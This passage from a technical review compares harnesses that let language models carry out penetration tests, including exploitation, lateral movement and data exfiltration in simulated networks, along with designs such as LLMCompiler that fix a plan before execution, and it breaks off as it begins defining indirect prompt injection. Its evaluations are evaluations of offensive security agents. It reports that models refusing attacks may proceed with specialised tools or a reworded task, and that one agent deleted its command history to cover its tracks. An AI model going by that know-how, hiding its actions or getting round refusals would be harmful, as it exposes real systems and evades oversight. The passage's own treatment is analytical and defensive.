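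Both claims need qualifying. *TESS* (2026) notes that PDDL had extensions for uncertain effects and partial observation by the mid-2000s. LLM-DP, an earlier system, uses a related idea. According to *SAGE* (2026), it keeps a symbolic model of the world alongside a language model. CheckMate's more specific contribution is that a language model writes an action's effects after the action has run, so nobody has to list the possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities. Earlier models of penetration testing needed such estimates, which are hard to obtain for real systems, and their computations grew too large.

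The drawback is that the planner can't plan past an unknown effect. Until the scan has finished, it can't reach any action that depends on the result. A planner designed for uncertainty could prepare a branch for each possible result, whereas CheckMate waits for the result and then plans again. Many important actions in a penetration test have unknown effects, so the planner's list must often contain little more than the actions whose preconditions already hold. In such cases, the planner mainly helps by keeping track of the facts and ruling out actions that make no sense yet, and long chains of reasoning matter less.

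### Results on the 120 containers

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on the same 120 containers and measured progress with eleven milestones. The first seven go from finding the machine's services, through confirming and exploiting a flaw, to gaining access as an ordinary user. The last four cover administrator rights, movement to other machines, and access to passwords or private data. People compared each run with the known solution to judge which milestones it had reached.

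CheckMate reached the seventh milestone in 88% of its attempts, while the specialised systems rarely got past the fourth. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20% over Claude Code but do not say whether they mean percentage points. The test provides little evidence about performance on the last four milestones, because a container with a single application may offer no way to reach them.

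The cost and time comparison used 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code had solved, with both running the same language model. Each task was run three times to measure consistency. The table's cost and time figures for Claude Code were calculated from the reported savings of 53% and 54%.

| Measure | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $0.68 | about $1.45 |
| Average time per task | 7.75 minutes | about 17 minutes |
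| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time | 0.093 | 0.325 |

The last two rows give the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For a task that costs $1 on average, a value of 0.129 means the cost typically varies by about 13 cents, and 0.451 means about 45 cents. This variation matters when budgeting for many tests.

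If each run had a 91% chance of success, only about 75% of tasks would be solved in all three runs, since 0.91³ ≈ 0.75. Claude Code may therefore have failed in only about one run in eleven.

Wang and colleagues say CheckMate costs less because its language model writes less text. Claude Code has to write out every intermediate thought and plan, and the user pays for that text. CheckMate's planner does part of this work without a language model.

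The difference is particularly clear on one container, where CheckMate needed three steps to gain full control of the machine. It scanned all the ports and identified the application, checked the application's web page to confirm the exact version, and ran the tool that matched that version.

Claude Code used 26 steps. Its first two commands failed because they needed administrator rights on its own machine. It could have rerun them with those rights, but wrote its own scanning scripts instead. It scanned the first 100 ports, then 1,000, then a list of common ones, and found the relevant port only when it widened the range further. It kept switching between approaches. Although it had found the application's version, it didn't connect the version with the best-suited tool, and it spent much of its time on two less effective tools.

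### Comparisons with retrieval and a plan file

Wang and colleagues tested whether two simpler additions to Claude Code would bring the same gains. One was retrieval from a collection that described more than 14,000 specialised tools. The other was a plan file in JSON, a structured text format, which Claude Code updated after every command and used to choose its next step.

They ran all four methods on 20 tasks, three times each. Every method gained access at least once, so they compared the methods on cost, time and consistency. Retrieval and the plan file made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was the cheapest, fastest and most consistent.

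The plan-file result suggests that a structured record isn't enough if the language model has to maintain it and derive the next step from it. However, the comparison leaves out the most informative variant, Claude Code with CheckMate's templates as ready-made tools and no planner, so it doesn't show how much the planner contributed beyond the templates. Incalmo, another system for security testing, comes close to this variant, since it gives a language model ready-made tasks and lets it make the plan.

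*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that the templates matter a great deal on tasks like these. The paper examines 200 failed runs of five systems and sorts the failures into two kinds. Better tooling can fix those caused by missing tools or knowledge, but not those caused by poor planning or lost information.

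On tasks that typically take one to three steps, 68% of the failures were of a kind that better tools can fix. On a network of five machines, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% came from planning. CheckMate was tested on containers that each held one application, and its example run took three steps. The planner should help most on longer tasks across several machines, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

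### Why the number of steps matters

If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the attempt, an agent completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. At 98% reliability per step, it completes three steps 94% of the time, but 26 steps only 59% of the time. To complete 26 steps 94% of the time, it would need 99.8% reliability per step.

Real agents can retry failed steps. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its reliability per step rises from 98% to 99.8%, and it completes all 26 steps about 95% of the time. A long run can therefore be nearly as reliable as a short one, but the retries add to its cost. Claude Code recovered from its failed commands this way, but it took many extra steps.

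The comparison is also slightly too favourable to CheckMate, because each of its steps can use a language model to choose the action, run it and read the output. Three steps may therefore depend on nine model decisions, which would all succeed 83% of the time if each were 98% reliable. Templates should make running commands more than 98% reliable, and simple programs read some of the output, so the overall success rate under these assumptions is between 83% and 94%.

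The arithmetic shows most clearly that errors an agent doesn't notice are much more harmful than those it does. A command with a wrong option usually returns an error message, but no such message follows when the agent misreads an output, and in CheckMate the misreading goes into the state.

### Errors in the planner's state

Suppose the perceptor reads a version number as 5 when the output shows 3. The planner then offers tests for flaws in version 5, all of which fail. The test that would have worked never appears on the list, because its precondition is false in the planner's records. If the perceptor later records the right version, the state contains both versions. As in the example of the coloured rings, the planner doesn't detect the contradiction.

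Several systems made this kind of misreading in the tests by Peng and colleagues. They found encoded text on a site's home page, mistook it for the secret they were supposed to find, and stopped. This happened with stronger language models too. CheckMate has no separate step that checks the perceptor's facts against the raw output.

The published algorithm makes such errors permanent because it never removes facts, even for actions whose effects are known in advance. But facts can become false during a test, for example when an application crashes, a connection closes, or an administrator changes a password. The planner would then continue to offer actions that depend on the old fact.

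Leaving out deletions also lets a program quickly work out everything that is reachable, even with a large library. An action that is possible once stays possible, so the program can keep adding facts until nothing new appears. But an action also stays on the list after the system has tried it. Wang and colleagues say that CheckMate avoids repeating actions, yet their pseudocode has no line that removes one, so the software must keep track of which actions it has tried in some other way.

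When CheckMate runs out of actions, it reports that the task is unsolvable. A complete planner that ran out of states would have proved this, but CheckMate has shown only that its library contains nothing more to try, given the facts it has recorded. A client who took the report as proof that a system is secure would be seriously mistaken.

### Who makes the decisions

Wang and colleagues write that CheckMate uses the language model only to carry out simple tasks and interpret output, and leaves long-term planning to the planner. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes it as a symbolic planner with a language model that translates scan output.

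These descriptions leave out the language model's role in choosing actions. In the published algorithm, the planner lists the available actions and the model picks from them. In the three-step example, the model ranked the actions at each stage and chose to check the version first, which may well explain much of the difference from Claude Code's 26 steps. The planner made this choice easier by offering a short list of sensible actions.

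CheckMate's algorithm gives the model no particular help with choosing among the actions on its list. Deng and colleagues think agents need the most help with this choice, because they can't tell whether a path will take three steps or thirty. Their system, PentestGPT v2, estimates how many steps remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the model's context is and how often similar attempts have worked, and uses these estimates to decide when to give up on a path. In their tests, adding such estimates to agents reduced the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%. CheckMate could use similar estimates to rank its actions.

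The published algorithm limits the model to a list of actions, so if the library has no action for an unusual flaw, the model can't propose one, even if it recognises the flaw. If there is no predicate for a clue, such as a remark in an error message, the perceptor has nowhere to record it and the planner can't use it. The delivery planner had the same problem with the note on the shop's door.

Wang and colleagues write that existing systems either define a fixed set of skills and states or rely on a language model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. They consider the first kind too restrictive and the second hard to improve systematically. They leave open which actions penetration testing requires and how to represent the state of a target. CheckMate lets developers add new kinds of facts, but someone has to think of them first. *MazeRunner* (2026) similarly criticizes classical planning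 in this field as logically consistent but brittle against real systems whose inner workings are unknown.

### How far the results carry

The cost and time figures cover only tasks that both systems solved. The comparison is fair for those tasks but leaves out the difficult ones, where an agent may spend a long time before it fails. The difference in average cost per test across all 120 containers could be larger or smaller than 53%.

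The perfect consistency score has a similar limit. If the three-run test used the same 20 tasks, as seems likely, CheckMate succeeded in all 60 runs, which suggests a failure rate below about 5% on tasks of this kind. The result doesn't show how consistent CheckMate is on tasks it solves only sometimes, and those can be common. He and colleagues cite a study in which five agents each attempted the same attack 100 times, with success rates from 25% to 85%. An agent with an 85% success rate would succeed three times in a row in 61% of cases, so three runs of a single task reveal little about consistency.

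The choice of targets also favoured CheckMate. Vulhub consists of applications with published flaws, and security specialists wrote the tools in CheckMate's library largely for such flaws. Where a flaw and a tool match, much of the work is identifying the application and looking up the right tool. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 flaws had a matching action in the library. In a real test, the tester doesn't know whether a flaw exists, and any flaw may be one that nobody has described.

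A language model may also have memorised the published flaws from its training data. For this reason, Wang and colleagues avoided puzzle collections with many published solutions and removed identifying names from the containers. Peng and colleagues point out that removing the names stops a model from recognising a container by its name, but not from recalling how to exploit a particular flaw. Since both systems used the same model, memorisation should have affected them similarly.

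The baseline is now old, since Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year ago, and better models tend to reduce the differences between systems. Deng and colleagues tested five specialised systems on 104 web security tasks. The systems solved between 27% and 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The weakest system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the strongest with GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues argue that many designs only compensate for weaknesses that the next model won't have, such as a short memory or poor knowledge of tools.

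By this argument, CheckMate's templates may lose value as models learn to use specialised tools, while an external record of the state should remain useful for long tasks. Only a new test could confirm these predictions. Dos Santos cites CheckMate's gains as evidence that the harness matters when the model stays the same, but relies on the original figures rather than repeating the experiment.

### What the April 2026 review found about plan structures

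Peng and colleagues reviewed the designs of many systems and classified their plans as sequences, trees or graphs. They placed CheckMate among those with graphs because its preconditions and effects link actions. In their view, a graph helps an agent remember what it has found, return to an earlier branch and explore several branches at once. They also warn that agents can get stuck in local loops, that a rigid structure can keep the model from investigating something in depth, and that false information in the graph distorts all later planning.

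They then tested 13 open-source systems, not including CheckMate, and two simple baselines on 22 web security challenges. All the systems used the same model, DeepSeek v3.2, and attempted each challenge twice. Harder challenges were worth more points, and the maximum total score was 130. The table shows some of the results.

| System | How it plans | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | sequence, with several attempts in parallel | 88 |
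| LuaN1ao | graph | 83 |
| Kimi CLI with a simple prompt | one step at a time | 72 |
| Claude Code with a simple prompt | one step at a time | 69 |
| VulnBot | graph | 27 |
| PentestGPT, automated version | tree | 18 |

The two baselines were general coding agents with a terminal and a short prompt, and each beat nine of the 13 specialised systems. The two systems with graphs performed very differently, so the type of structure alone doesn't explain the results.

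CheckMate can return to gathering information at any time, which makes it closer to LuaN1ao than to VulnBot. LuaN1ao revises its graph after each result and keeps a second graph of confirmed findings, which it uses in later decisions. VulnBot gathers information, scans for flaws and exploits them in three fixed phases. If the first phase misses something, the later ones can't make up for it, however well they revise their own graphs.

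The logs also show that a fixed structure can hinder a model. Tinyctfer, which runs on Claude Code, has to test each idea by writing a Python script, while the Claude Code baseline can use the terminal directly. In one challenge, Tinyctfer recorded only that the site had blocked an attempt. The baseline saw the site's full reply, including what the site didn't allow, so it could adapt its next attempt. CheckMate's perceptor may similarly discard useful details when it reduces a page of output to a few predicates.

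Stored knowledge could also hurt performance. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six systems, and four improved. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57, because its list of example passwords had narrowed its guesses so much that it often failed to log in. Without the list, the model found the right password by itself.

Changing the language model often had a larger effect than changing the system's design. When Peng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek v3.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, CTFSOLVER rose from 88 to 106 points and a simpler system, XBow-Competition, rose from 77 to 99. XBow-Competition with Opus therefore outscored the best system that used DeepSeek.

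Results from one challenge, which involved a published flaw in a common web server, support CheckMate's use of ready-made actions. The systems tested identified the flaw in 25 of the 30 runs, but in 17 of these they couldn't construct a working attack. Only CTFSOLVER succeeded both times. Its developers had stored a tested check for this flaw, which the software ran without waiting for the model to request it. When Peng and colleagues removed the stored checks, CTFSOLVER failed both times.

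## Incalmo, a language model that plans with ready-made tasks

In Incalmo, the language model makes the whole plan, but it has to use five ready-made tasks, which ordinary code carries out. In CheckMate, the model only picks from the possible actions that a planner lists. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) designed Incalmo for red-team exercises, a form of penetration test in which testers usually have to work through several machines to reach their target. An exercise therefore takes many more steps than CheckMate's tests on single applications.

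In 2025, Incalmo did far better than agents that wrote their own commands. Newer models have since done some of the same work with standard tools and little extra software, so it is unclear how long ready-made tasks will remain useful.

### Why earlier agents failed

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic first tested five existing systems on ten simulated networks. Each network contained critical assets, which were specific machines or data that the system had to reach. Four systems used language models. The fifth, Caldera, chose from more than 1,000 prewritten actions without one.

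Only one system reached any critical asset. It gave a language model a command line and a prompt written with the help of a security expert, and it obtained some of the data in two of the ten networks.

To find out why the systems failed, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each network and compared it by hand with the systems' logs. For the best system, 47% to 90% of tasks were irrelevant, depending on the language model and the network. It carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks with incorrect commands. An incorrect command did more damage in a network than on a single machine, because failing to enter one machine also hid everything beyond it.

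The other systems made similar mistakes. PentestGPT often tried to cover its tracks by deleting the command history on its own machine, and Caldera frequently attacked the machine it was running on. When PentestGPT found a web server, it recommended looking for weaknesses but didn't say how.

Singer and colleagues think a long record of commands and their output also makes it harder for a model to keep to a plan. In one run, the best system issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text. A single command added more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

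Other researchers had tried to fix these problems with better prompts, summaries, and models that criticise their own commands. Singer and colleagues argue that the model was working at the wrong level of detail. Human experts plan in stages, such as finding out what is on a network, and rely on proven tools for the details.

### Five tasks and the code behind them

Incalmo's model can ask for five tasks:

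- scan a network,
- look for useful information on a machine,
- move to another machine,
- gain higher privileges on a machine,
- copy data out of the network.

For each task, developers wrote a program that turns the request into commands. Singer and colleagues call these programs task agents, although they contain no language model. A task agent looks up the details it needs, such as which known flaw affects a machine, and runs a tested tool.

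The model doesn't request tasks one at a time. It writes a short Python function that returns a list of tasks or a question about the network. In the delivery example from the start of the report, such a function could look like this:

```python
def next_tasks(state):
    waiting = state.packages(at="depot")
    return [Deliver(p, "shop") for p in waiting]
```

A developer has programmed all the loading, driving and unloading once, as the task `Deliver`. The model writes the same three lines whether there are two packages or two hundred, and is never shown the individual commands.

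Two services help the model choose. One stores known facts about the network as structured data, which programs update after each task by reading the tools' output. The model queries this store when it needs a fact, so the facts don't have to stay in its context. The other suggests possible paths to a target by trying every combination of known flaws and connections between machines. Singer and colleagues found this simple search fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines.

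In planning terms, the first service keeps the state and the second does part of a planner's search, but the model doesn't have to use either. The tasks also have no formal preconditions, so the model can choose one that makes no sense at that point. It then gets an error or an empty result.

Letting the model choose allows it to change course. In a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, Claude Sonnet 4 first chose a server that led nowhere, then tried another and eventually copied data from all 48 databases.

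### Results on 40 networks

The full benchmark, MHBench, has 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. A program generated 30 of them, and Singer and colleagues based the other ten on published network layouts and real incidents. They compared Incalmo with the best earlier system, which gave the model a command line and an expert's prompt, and used Sonnet 4 for both. Each system had five attempts per network and 75 minutes per attempt.

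| Result over five attempts | Incalmo | Command line with expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a critical asset at least once | 37 networks | 3 networks |
| Reached a critical asset every time | 28 | 0 |
| Reached at least half of the critical assets | 21 | 0 |
| Reached all of them | 9 | 0 |

The first row is a lenient measure, because a system that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Incalmo also leads clearly in the second row, which is stricter. Successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

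Incalmo's failures came mostly from the model's choices. In some runs it stopped after reaching one asset. In many, it never queried the path service, which could have shown that there was more to explore. The three networks where Incalmo always failed required a scan from outside and another from inside, and the model didn't seem to take into account that the two could give different results. A domain model could distinguish the scans with a predicate such as scanned(network, from), so that a planner would treat the second as a separate step still to do.

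Singer and colleagues also ran Incalmo with ten language models on the ten networks from the first test. Each model succeeded on six to nine networks. Smaller models with Incalmo reached a critical asset in nine of the ten networks, while larger models with the command line did so in two. The smaller models were less efficient, however. Claude Haiku 3.5 once lost 35 minutes by entering all 15 public web servers a second time, although a record of the first time was available.

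The same researchers built the tasks and the test networks, which probably favoured Incalmo. In an account of the project's first results, Anthropic acknowledged that the developers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. The networks also had no defenders, and every flaw in them was already public. OpenAI's reasoning models are missing from the results because their safeguards blocked the tests.

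### Which parts made the difference

Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered.

| Version | What the model chooses from | What writes the commands | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | five tasks, with both services | code | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| No services for the model | five tasks | code | 1 to 5 fewer |
| No high-level tasks | 19 small actions, with both services | code | 0 of 10 |
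| Language-model task agents | five tasks, with both services | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The most informative version gave the model 19 small actions, such as reading a file, that mirror the ones Incalmo's own code uses to carry out the five tasks. The model therefore had similar abilities in smaller pieces. This version failed on every network with all ten language models, although the plain command line had achieved something on two of the ten. A fixed list of actions therefore didn't help by itself, and each action also had to cover a whole stage of the work.

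In the last row, language models replaced the coded task agents, and Sonnet 3.5 both planned the tasks and carried them out. When Singer and colleagues replaced only one agent at a time, the system could still succeed on all three networks, depending on which agent they replaced. For example, it succeeded on all three when a language model replaced only the agent that moved between machines. This is what one would expect if each replacement adds some risk of failure, because the risks compound, as they do over a long series of steps.

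The test was small, and each language-model agent could take only ten turns per task, so a longer limit might have helped. Singer and colleagues report similar results with Sonnet 4. They suggest using language-model agents for cases the coded agents don't cover, such as flaws that nobody has described. This would loosen a restriction in both Incalmo and CheckMate, whose models can't act on flaws that their libraries don't cover.

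No version used an ordinary search program to choose among the five tasks. Caldera planned without a language model, but with a different set of actions. The experiments therefore show that the tasks mattered a great deal, but not how much the language model's planning added.

### Newer models with standard tools

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could now succeed on "a minority of the networks" in the same kind of test. It used a command line and freely available security tools, without the special toolkit that earlier models had needed. Schneier (2026), a security specialist, quotes the update in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*.

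A companion page from Anthropic compares three setups on the Equifax simulation:

| Model | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | standard | gave up without finding the target network |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Incalmo | copied data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | standard | copied data from at least two databases; succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts |

Without Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 spent its time exploring its own machine and concluded that the environment was too restricted. With Incalmo, the same model finished the exercise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Sonnet 3.5 could already reason about strategy when something else handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to find another approach when its first one failed.

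Sonnet 4.5 had more of that knowledge. It recognised the flaw from memory and wrote its own code to exploit it, work that a task agent would previously have done. The flaw has been public since 2017 and is well documented, so the result is weak evidence about less familiar flaws. The model also succeeded in two of five attempts, which is compatible with almost any success rate between 5% and 85%.

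Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine test networks without the toolkit. One generation of models had therefore replaced only part of what Incalmo provided, and only on some networks some of the time.

### Cochise, a harness of 630 lines

By 2026, much simpler software was enough for some tests. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) present a 630-line harness that researchers can read in full and use as a baseline. They count about 4,900 lines in Incalmo's core and 9,100 in the core of CAI, another security agent.

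Cochise uses a language model in two roles. As the planner, it keeps a tree of tasks as ordinary text and picks the next one. For each task, the harness starts a new executor, which writes commands, reads the results and corrects its own errors. When the executor finishes or reaches its limit, it returns a summary, and the harness discards the rest of its record. This keeps the text short and stops confused reasoning from carrying over into the next task. Any changes the executor made to the target remain.

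The division resembles Incalmo's, but Cochise has no ready-made tasks. The language model writes every command, using the tools installed on a standard security-testing system.

Happe and Cito tested it on Game of Active Directory, a public practice environment with five Windows servers. These belong to three domains, which are groups of computers and accounts under common administration. Cochise starts on a machine that already has access to the internal network. Each of two models had five runs:

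| | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Took over at least one domain | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Took over all three | 3 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| Accounts taken over per hour | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Cost per hour | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Cost per account | $0.11 | $0.74 |

Opus worked more than twice as fast, but each account cost almost seven times as much. For both models, speed varied between runs by about half the average.

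These results don't show that Cochise can replace Incalmo. Cochise's target was a flat network, where machines can reach each other directly, and Happe and Cito compare it to the network of a badly maintained small company. Incalmo's networks had separate segments, and its three complete failures came from not understanding them. Cochise also started inside the network and used newer models. A fair comparison would require running both harnesses with the same model on the same networks.

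Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler coding agent, in pilot runs. It completed the first break-in but got no further, partly because, they believe, it had no way to manage long tasks. They caution that they tried only one combination of agent and model.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older PentestGPT setup with a newer autonomous harness that uses Claude. The newer system completes whole sequences of steps that the older one doesn't, though the older one still completes about half the subtasks on machines it never fully solves. Both the harness and the model changed, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

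### The Booz Allen test

A result from September 2026 seems to point the other way. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, reports that an attack harness brought Claude Sonnet close to the performance of the leading model, Claude Mythos. The firm concludes that a harness can matter at least as much as the model.

The firm had ranked 18 models by how well they did without a harness. Each model controlled a real machine and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or supporting software. Its score was the average of two parts, each out of 100. The first measured whether it could find flaws in compiled software. The second measured how far it got through an attack on a defended network, based on logs and sensors on the network rather than the model's own reports.

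| Model | Finding flaws | Progress through the network | Overall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | 15 |

Booz Allen doesn't describe the harness or report Sonnet's score with it, the number of runs, or which part of the test Sonnet repeated. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* treats the result as closing the full gap of 67 points, but that is true only if Sonnet also matched Mythos at finding flaws. If the harness had raised only the network score, from 27 to 86, Sonnet's overall score would have been 43, which would have put it fourth.

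The harness may also have changed whether the model was willing to attack. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse in one setting but go ahead when given specialised tools or a different description of the task. A low score without a harness may therefore reflect refusals as well as a lack of ability, and the report doesn't separate the two. The Next Web points out that Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

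Even if the result is as strong as Booz Allen suggests, it doesn't contradict the Cochise result. Booz Allen compared using a harness with using none, and Cochise is itself a harness, with a plan, summaries and a fresh record for each task. Booz Allen also writes that "relatively simple supporting software" closed much of the gap for less capable models. Both results fit the idea that a capable model needs some support but not necessarily ready-made tasks.

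Models without a harness have continued to improve. In an update dated 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) tested 30 models, again without supporting software. Three had reached what the firm calls autonomous frontier capability, whereas in September only one model could complete a whole attack. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, gained full control of the test network in every attempt.

### Whether the structure is only temporary

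Happe and Cito ask whether specialised security harnesses will always be needed or only make up for models that aren't yet good enough. In their field, simpler harnesses with better models have gradually replaced the complex early ones, and developers of coding agents face the same question. Happe and Cito expect tasks to need less structure over time, but give several reasons to keep some of it.

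One argument for adding structure is that not everyone can use the largest models. Some organisations run smaller models themselves to keep their data on their own machines or avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Incalmo's results with small models support this argument, though all ten models in that test came from commercial providers. Singer and colleagues got no meaningful results from the open models they tried, which didn't follow the instructions reliably. Cochise's own test is mixed evidence, because the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash took over all three domains as often as Opus 4.7 did, with very little structure.

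Happe and Cito also value the records that a harness produces. In Cochise, every task has a stated goal, and the executor returns its findings in a fixed form. The log labels each call to the language model with its purpose, so researchers can work out what share of the cost went to revising the plan or recovering from failed commands. They can also compare runs by different models because every run produces the same kind of log. Such records would have helped Singer and colleagues, who had to read logs by hand to sort relevant tasks from irrelevant ones when they diagnosed earlier agents for the Incalmo paper.

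A harness can also limit what an agent may do, which matters more as models become more capable. Every action passes through the harness, so the harness can log it, block it, or ask a person or another model to approve it. Cochise runs on a different machine from the one where its commands take effect, so the agent can't change its own program or logs, and the target network can stay disconnected from the internet.

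Within those boundaries, Cochise's agent can run any command. Arbitrary commands are hard to check in advance because many different commands can have the same effect. A task-level interface makes checking easier. A planner could limit targets with a precondition, and the code for Incalmo's five tasks could enforce the same limit. The model could not get around it because it would have no way to run commands of its own.

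Incalmo's interface does not by itself restrict the model to its five tasks. The model requests tasks by writing Python functions, which may use the standard library to open files and network connections. To enforce the limit, the harness must also run those functions in a sandbox that blocks any other action.

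## Tool-call graphs and plans fixed before execution

Incalmo's model writes each function only after it has seen the results of the previous one. Other systems fix the whole plan before any tool runs, and an ordinary program then follows it. Researchers first tried this with language models to save time and money. It now also helps defend agents against hostile text in the documents they read, because the plan is already fixed by the time they read it.

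### LLMCompiler

A step-by-step agent calls its language model before every tool call, even when the next lookup doesn't depend on the last one. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, had the model write all the calls at once. Their system, LLMCompiler, is modeled on compilers, which prepare code for a processor and work out which instructions can run at the same time.

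One of their examples asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to grow to exceed Apple's. The model's plan looks roughly like this:

```
$1 = search("Microsoft market cap")
$2 = search("Apple market cap")
$3 = math("$2 / $1")
```

`$1` and `$2` are placeholders for results that don't exist yet. The calculation uses both, so it has to wait for the two searches, which can run at the same time. The plan is therefore a graph with an arrow from each search to the calculation. A simple program starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready and fills in the placeholders. The model then reads the results and either answers or, if needed, writes a new plan.

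Suppose that a model call takes two seconds and a tool call takes one. The table compares the two methods on this question.

| | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 4 (one before each tool call, one to answer) | 2 (plan and answer) |
| Time for model calls | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Time for tools | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total | 11 seconds | 6 seconds |

With ten companies to look up, the step-by-step agent would need 35 seconds. LLMCompiler would still need about six, plus the time to write a longer plan. LLMCompiler also saves money, because a step-by-step agent sends its growing record back to the model with every call.

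Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct, a common design for step-by-step agents, using GPT models from 2023.

| Benchmark | What a question needs | Time, ReAct | Time, LLMCompiler | Correct, ReAct | Correct, LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 lookups | 7.1 s | 4.0 s | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Movie recommendation | 8 lookups | 20.5 s | 5.5 s | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| ParallelQA | lookups, then calculations | 35.9 s | 16.7 s | 89.1% | 89.4% |

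The cost fell by a factor of 6.7 on the movie questions and 4.7 on ParallelQA. Accuracy barely changed except on the movie questions. ReAct sometimes repeated a search or answered before it had all the results, and extra instructions in its prompt didn't fully prevent this.

Much of the time saved came from running calls in parallel, which doesn't require a complete plan. While Kim and colleagues were working on LLMCompiler, OpenAI released a feature that lets a model request several calls in one step. The feature took 4.4 seconds on HotpotQA, 7.4 on the movie questions and 19.3 on ParallelQA, and was only slightly slower than LLMCompiler on two of the three. But it needs another model call whenever one group of calls depends on the results of another, and on ParallelQA it cost two and a half times as much as LLMCompiler.

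On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler with GPT-4 took 26.7 seconds and bought a suitable item in 55.6% of cases, while ReAct took 19.9 seconds and did so in 35.2%. LLMCompiler succeeded more often because it opened every item a search returned, whereas ReAct often bought one before looking at enough of the others.

Placeholders only capture dependencies in which one call uses the result of another. In the delivery example, driving must come before unloading, but unloading doesn't use any value that driving returns. Togarepi and colleagues' test would put an arrow between the two, but a graph built from placeholders alone would not. This omission hardly matters for lookups, which change nothing and make up most of the calls in these tests. If the calls send messages or delete files, the plan needs some other way to express the order.

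### Workflows that a developer writes

LLMCompiler's model writes a new plan for every question. If a company already has a set procedure, a developer can instead write it once as a program that uses the model only inside particular steps. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls such a program a blueprint. In one example, a Java application runs out of memory. An experienced engineer checks the memory statistics, saves a copy of the memory if it is full, and analyses the copy. The blueprint for this problem always follows the same order. It calls the model for tasks such as reading an error log, and code checks the model's answer and decides what happens next.

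They tested the design on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The agent has to use the company's database and keep to its written policy. With the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was:

| | Ordinary tool calls | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 69.2% | 77.0% |
| Airline | 46.0% | 56.0% |

Qiu and colleagues report an average gain of 10.1 percentage points, from 57.6% to 67.7%, but the plain average of the blueprint's two scores is 66.5%, a gain of 8.9 points. They attribute much of the improvement to a step that pauses each proposed action, compares it with the rules and prompts the model to reconsider. This helps when a customer requests something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket.

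The number of tool calls fell from 9 to 7 in one airline task and from 11 to 2 in one shop task. These are selected examples, so they don't show the average reduction. The larger drop came from a developer combining a whole sequence of calls, such as checking the stock, looking up the price and applying a discount, into a single tool. Incalmo's ready-made tasks reduce the model's work in the same way.

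In a later version of the paper, each step has preconditions and postconditions that code checks before and after it runs. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests with budgets and other constraints, the system solved 35.6% of the tasks, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents that used the same model. The blueprint's plans broke 11 constraints in total, compared with 275 for ATLAS.

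Qiu and colleagues also describe two blueprints in use at a company. The one for memory failures cut the time to a draft report from about 30 minutes to five, and the one for crashes in a mobile app cut it from about four hours to eight minutes. A person reviews every draft and accepts about 60% of the memory reports unchanged. There was no control group, so other changes at the company may account for part of the gain. When Qiu and colleagues removed one of the checks, the memory workflow analysed an empty file and reported a leak it had made up. With the check in place, the workflow stops at that step, and an engineer can see where the problem is.

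Someone has to write each blueprint, and the two in use are about 300 lines long. A person working with an AI assistant finished more than 90% of 53 workflows within five rounds of discussion. Qiu and colleagues recommend the method for settled procedures and consider ordinary agents better for open-ended problems.

### Plans that hostile text cannot change

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or shared file that an agent may read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Training models to ignore these instructions helps but provides no guarantee.

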